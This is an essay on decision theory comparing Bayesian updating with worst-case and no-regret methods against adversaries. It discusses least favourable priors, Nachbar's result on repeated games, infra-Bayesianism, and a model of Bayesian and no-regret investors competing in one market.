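This example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who said that an account of reasoning fails only if it gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. The player's prior wasn't well calibrated, because it left out the truth. But a real forecaster's prior may also leave out the truth, and explaining a good method after someone has found it doesn't help anyone find it. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, a later forum post, argues that statisticians usually discover methods by looking for what works and only afterwards check whether the methods are Bayesian.

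### What the opponent can see

Yudkowsky also objected that the case for randomizing unfairly assumes the opponent can read all of a deterministic player's code but can't see a randomizing player's random numbers. Steinhardt answered that the difference is real, because a player can hide the source of its random numbers. He would happily assume that other parts of a strategy were hidden too if anyone could guarantee it.

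The assumption is in effect that a player can keep the internal state of its random number generator secret more easily than its whole strategy. This seems right for most betting and trading. An opponent can work out a strategy by watching the player, but the past output of a good generator gives practically no clue to the next number.

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger when the opponent can't read the player's strategy. Someone playing ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a stranger has little reason to assume the stranger knows their algorithm, and may win more by looking for the stranger's habits.

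### Statistics or game theory

Stucchio called the problem game theory because there may be no probability distribution to estimate. If slot machines pay out at random with fixed chances, a gambler can estimate those chances, but an opponent who sets each payout need not follow any distribution. Stucchio argued that the failure of Bayesian methods here doesn't make the problem frequentist, just as solving an equation for a wave isn't frequentist physics.

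He gave the example of a navy whose enemy has broken its code. If the navy orders its submarines to attack a particular ship, the enemy will defend that ship. If it tells them to choose targets at random, the broken code is of little use to the enemy. This randomness comes from the navy's own choice and doesn't describe anything the navy is trying to learn.

Stucchio is right about this, but the two subjects are less separate than he suggests. The algorithms that protect a gambler from an opponent also find the best machine when payouts are random, with guarantees in both cases. This helps because a gambler may not know which case applies. A player who learns that an opponent shows heads 70% of the time is also doing statistics, even though the opponent chose those moves.

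### The least favourable prior

A commenter on *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, another LessWrong essay, asked which Bayesian method plays randomly in rock-paper-scissors against an unknown adversary. The commenter pointed out that a player with any fixed model of the adversary might as well play deterministically. Someone else mentioned the least favourable prior, the belief under which a player's best expected payoff is lowest.

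In rock-paper-scissors, the least favourable prior is that the opponent will play each move with probability one third. Every move then earns zero on average, so choosing at random, which is the minimax strategy, is a best reply and counts as Bayesian. But always playing rock is also a best reply to this belief, and an opponent who notices will win every round. The belief therefore gives the player no reason to randomize. A Bayesian who expects the opponent to look for patterns does have a reason to avoid them, but needs a model of how the opponent searches for them.

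In some problems, the least favourable prior leads to only one answer. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, studied a forecaster who doesn't know how reliable its information is. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and a tipster who is right between 50% and 100% of the time says it will rise. Someone who knew the tipster's accuracy $\pi$ would put the chance of a rise at $\pi$. If the forecaster puts it at $a$, its regret is $(\pi - a)^2$. The largest possible regret is the greater of $(1 - a)^2$ and $(a - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which is smallest at $a = 3/4$, where both are 1/16. A Bayesian with the least favourable prior, under which the tipster is equally likely to be perfect or useless, will also put the chance at 75%.

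This prior would be strange as a real belief, because it changes with the number of tips the forecaster will see, and a tipster's accuracy doesn't depend on that number. With two tips, the probability that the tipster is perfect falls from 50% to about 41%. With a large number $n$, the prior gives a 52% chance that the tipster is useless and a 48% chance that its accuracy is about $\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 58% for 100 tips and 50.8% for 10,000.

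The least favourable prior therefore connects the two approaches without settling the dispute. A Bayesian can describe the worst-case answer as the best response to some belief, but normally has to solve the worst-case problem to find that belief. A commenter in the same discussion noted that a suitable prior may be hard to find even when it has been proved to exist.

### The price of robustness

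A forecaster who prepares for a bad source learns more slowly from a good one. Che and colleagues calculated how much more slowly when the tipster's accuracy is fixed and above 50%. For someone who knows the accuracy, the expected squared error shrinks exponentially, so doubling the number of tips roughly squares it, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001. For the worst-case forecaster, it shrinks in proportion to

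$$e^{-C\sqrt{n}}, \qquad C \approx 3.2\,(2\pi - 1),$$

so the same improvement takes about four times as many tips.

Suppose the tipster is right 70% of the time and 70 of 100 independent tips say that the share will rise. Someone who knows the tipster's accuracy will put the odds of a rise at more than 500 trillion to 1. By Che and colleagues' formula for large samples, the worst-case forecaster is about 99% sure. This difference hardly matters for most decisions, but it would matter to someone offering odds of 1,000 to 1 against a fall, who would need to be more than 99.9% sure of a rise to expect a profit.

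If the source really is the worst possible one, its accuracy is so close to 50% that the forecaster may never be sure of the answer, however many tips it collects. Many opponents are more harmful than this worst case. Che and colleagues assume that a tip is right at least half the time, but someone planting false signals might make most of them wrong, and their forecaster would then become confident of the wrong answer.

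### When both players model each other

The opponent may be a Bayesian too. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that two such players learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found an obstacle to choosing such priors. A simple version uses matching pennies and players who never randomize:

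1. Each player has a list of programs that the opponent might be using, and can learn to predict any program on it.
2. If the opponent's program is on the guesser's list, the guesser eventually predicts it and wins almost every round.
3. If the guesser's program is on the opponent's list, the opponent eventually wins almost every round.
4. Both can't win almost every round, so at least one player is using a program that the other left out.

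Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense and each player chooses a best reply to their own beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Nachbar later generalized the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). This supports Steinhardt's concern about opponents who are too complicated for the model. A faster computer won't necessarily help, because a player who uses it to consider more strategies may also choose a more complicated one.

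Players who randomize may be able to avoid the problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a class of strategies that can include best replies to beliefs about the same class, partly because it allows randomizing. The result applies to idealized players, whose choices a computer can approximate more and more closely without being able to detect when it has finished.

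The paper also discusses an earlier result by Foster and Young on matching pennies, where a rational player randomizes only if both choices seem exactly equally good. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, the choices are almost never exactly equal, and the players almost never learn to predict each other. The 2025 paper argues that this result doesn't apply to its class of strategies.

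The problem is also smaller when players want to be predictable. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every possible one. Such learning can happen in coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices. Betting and trading are often closer to matching pennies, where one player gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by avoiding a match.

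### Sets of probabilities

A player can combine the two approaches by using a set of probability distributions instead of just one. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set the player considers possible, the player chooses the action $a$ that achieves

$$\max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{payoff}(a)].$$

If the set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If it contains every distribution, the player considers only the worst case.

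Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a horse wins, and a bettor thinks the horse's chance of winning is between 45% and 60%. The bettor will buy the contract for less than 45 cents, sell it for more than 60 cents, and do neither at prices in between. The gap works like a market maker's spread, and it widens when the bettor knows less.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on this idea. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a set of distributions, and the player has a prior over these hypotheses. A hypothesis can be precise about one part of the world and leave another part open, so a poker player could use exact probabilities for the cards and assume the worst about the opponent's bets.

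Sets of probabilities can also describe data whose frequencies never settle. If a coin's share of heads keeps drifting between 40% and 60%, that range describes the coin better than any single probability could. Supporters think infra-Bayesianism can give long-run guarantees while keeping priors and updating.

The player still has to choose the set. A set that is too narrow may leave out the truth, as a bad prior can, while one that is too wide may lead the player to turn down every bet. The player also has to decide when to consider the worst case. Che and colleagues' forecaster chooses a rule before seeing any tips, and its worst-case regret falls as the number of tips grows. If the forecaster instead assumed a new worst source after seeing the tips, more tips wouldn't reduce its regret.

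### Bayesian and no-regret investors in one market

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, studied whether Bayesian or no-regret investors would keep their money. In their model, one of several outcomes is drawn each round with fixed probabilities. Investors divide all their wealth among contracts that each pay off on one outcome. An investor who knows the probabilities maximizes the long-run growth of their wealth by betting in proportion to them, which is Kelly's rule.

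If one investor puts 80% of its wealth on an outcome and another puts 70%, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 8/7 when the outcome occurs and by 2/3 when it doesn't. Easley and colleagues showed that the logarithm of this ratio changes by exactly the difference in the two investors' regrets. An investor's share of the market therefore shrinks towards zero if its regret exceeds a rival's by an amount that grows without limit.

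A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one has bounded expected regret. It eventually takes almost all the money from a no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing, even if that regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. But if every model on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and any no-regret learner eventually takes almost all its money.

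The next table applies the model to two outcomes, one with a true chance of 70%. It compares three investors with a rival who knows the true chance and starts with the same wealth. The third investor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance from past outcomes alone.

| Investor | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the chance is 80% | 6% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
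| Certain that the chance is 71% | 98% | 79% | 9% | Almost nothing |
| Uses Laplace's rule | 19% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |

The figures show typical wealth as a percentage of the rival's. An investor whose estimate is one point too high typically stays ahead of Laplace's rule for about 18,000 rounds, or 70 years of daily trading. A slightly wrong model can therefore do better than the rule for as long as most investors care about, even though it eventually falls behind.

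Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian, with a prior that gives every possible chance equal weight. Easley and colleagues point out a similar overlap between Bayesian updating and one of the standard no-regret algorithms. The important difference in the table is how many possibilities each investor considers. An investor that considers only a few learns quickly if the truth is among them, while one that considers every possibility learns more slowly but can't leave the truth out.

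Their simulations fit this explanation. In one, the true chance was 70%. The Bayesian's list of possible chances was 80%, 90% and 30%, while a no-regret learner's was 70%, 90% and 30%. The Bayesian had at least half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but the learner held nearly all of it over the last 500,000 of a million rounds. Since only the learner's list included the true chance, this result is better evidence about the lists than about the methods. In another simulation, both lists included the true chance, and the Bayesian won.

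Easley and colleagues also studied a Bayesian who has the right model but makes small random mistakes in weighing new data against old. Even if these mistakes average out to zero, its beliefs never settle completely, so it eventually loses to any investor who converges on the truth. This could take a very long time. If each mistake is 1%, old evidence typically loses half its weight only after about 14,000 rounds, so the Bayesian would usually still have overwhelming evidence for the right model.

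No investor in this market can influence the outcomes or tries to mislead the others, so the results show the harm a wrong model does when no one manipulates the data. An opponent who could control the outcomes, as someone is suspected of doing by heating the Paris thermometer, could choose ones that none of the Bayesian's models predicted.
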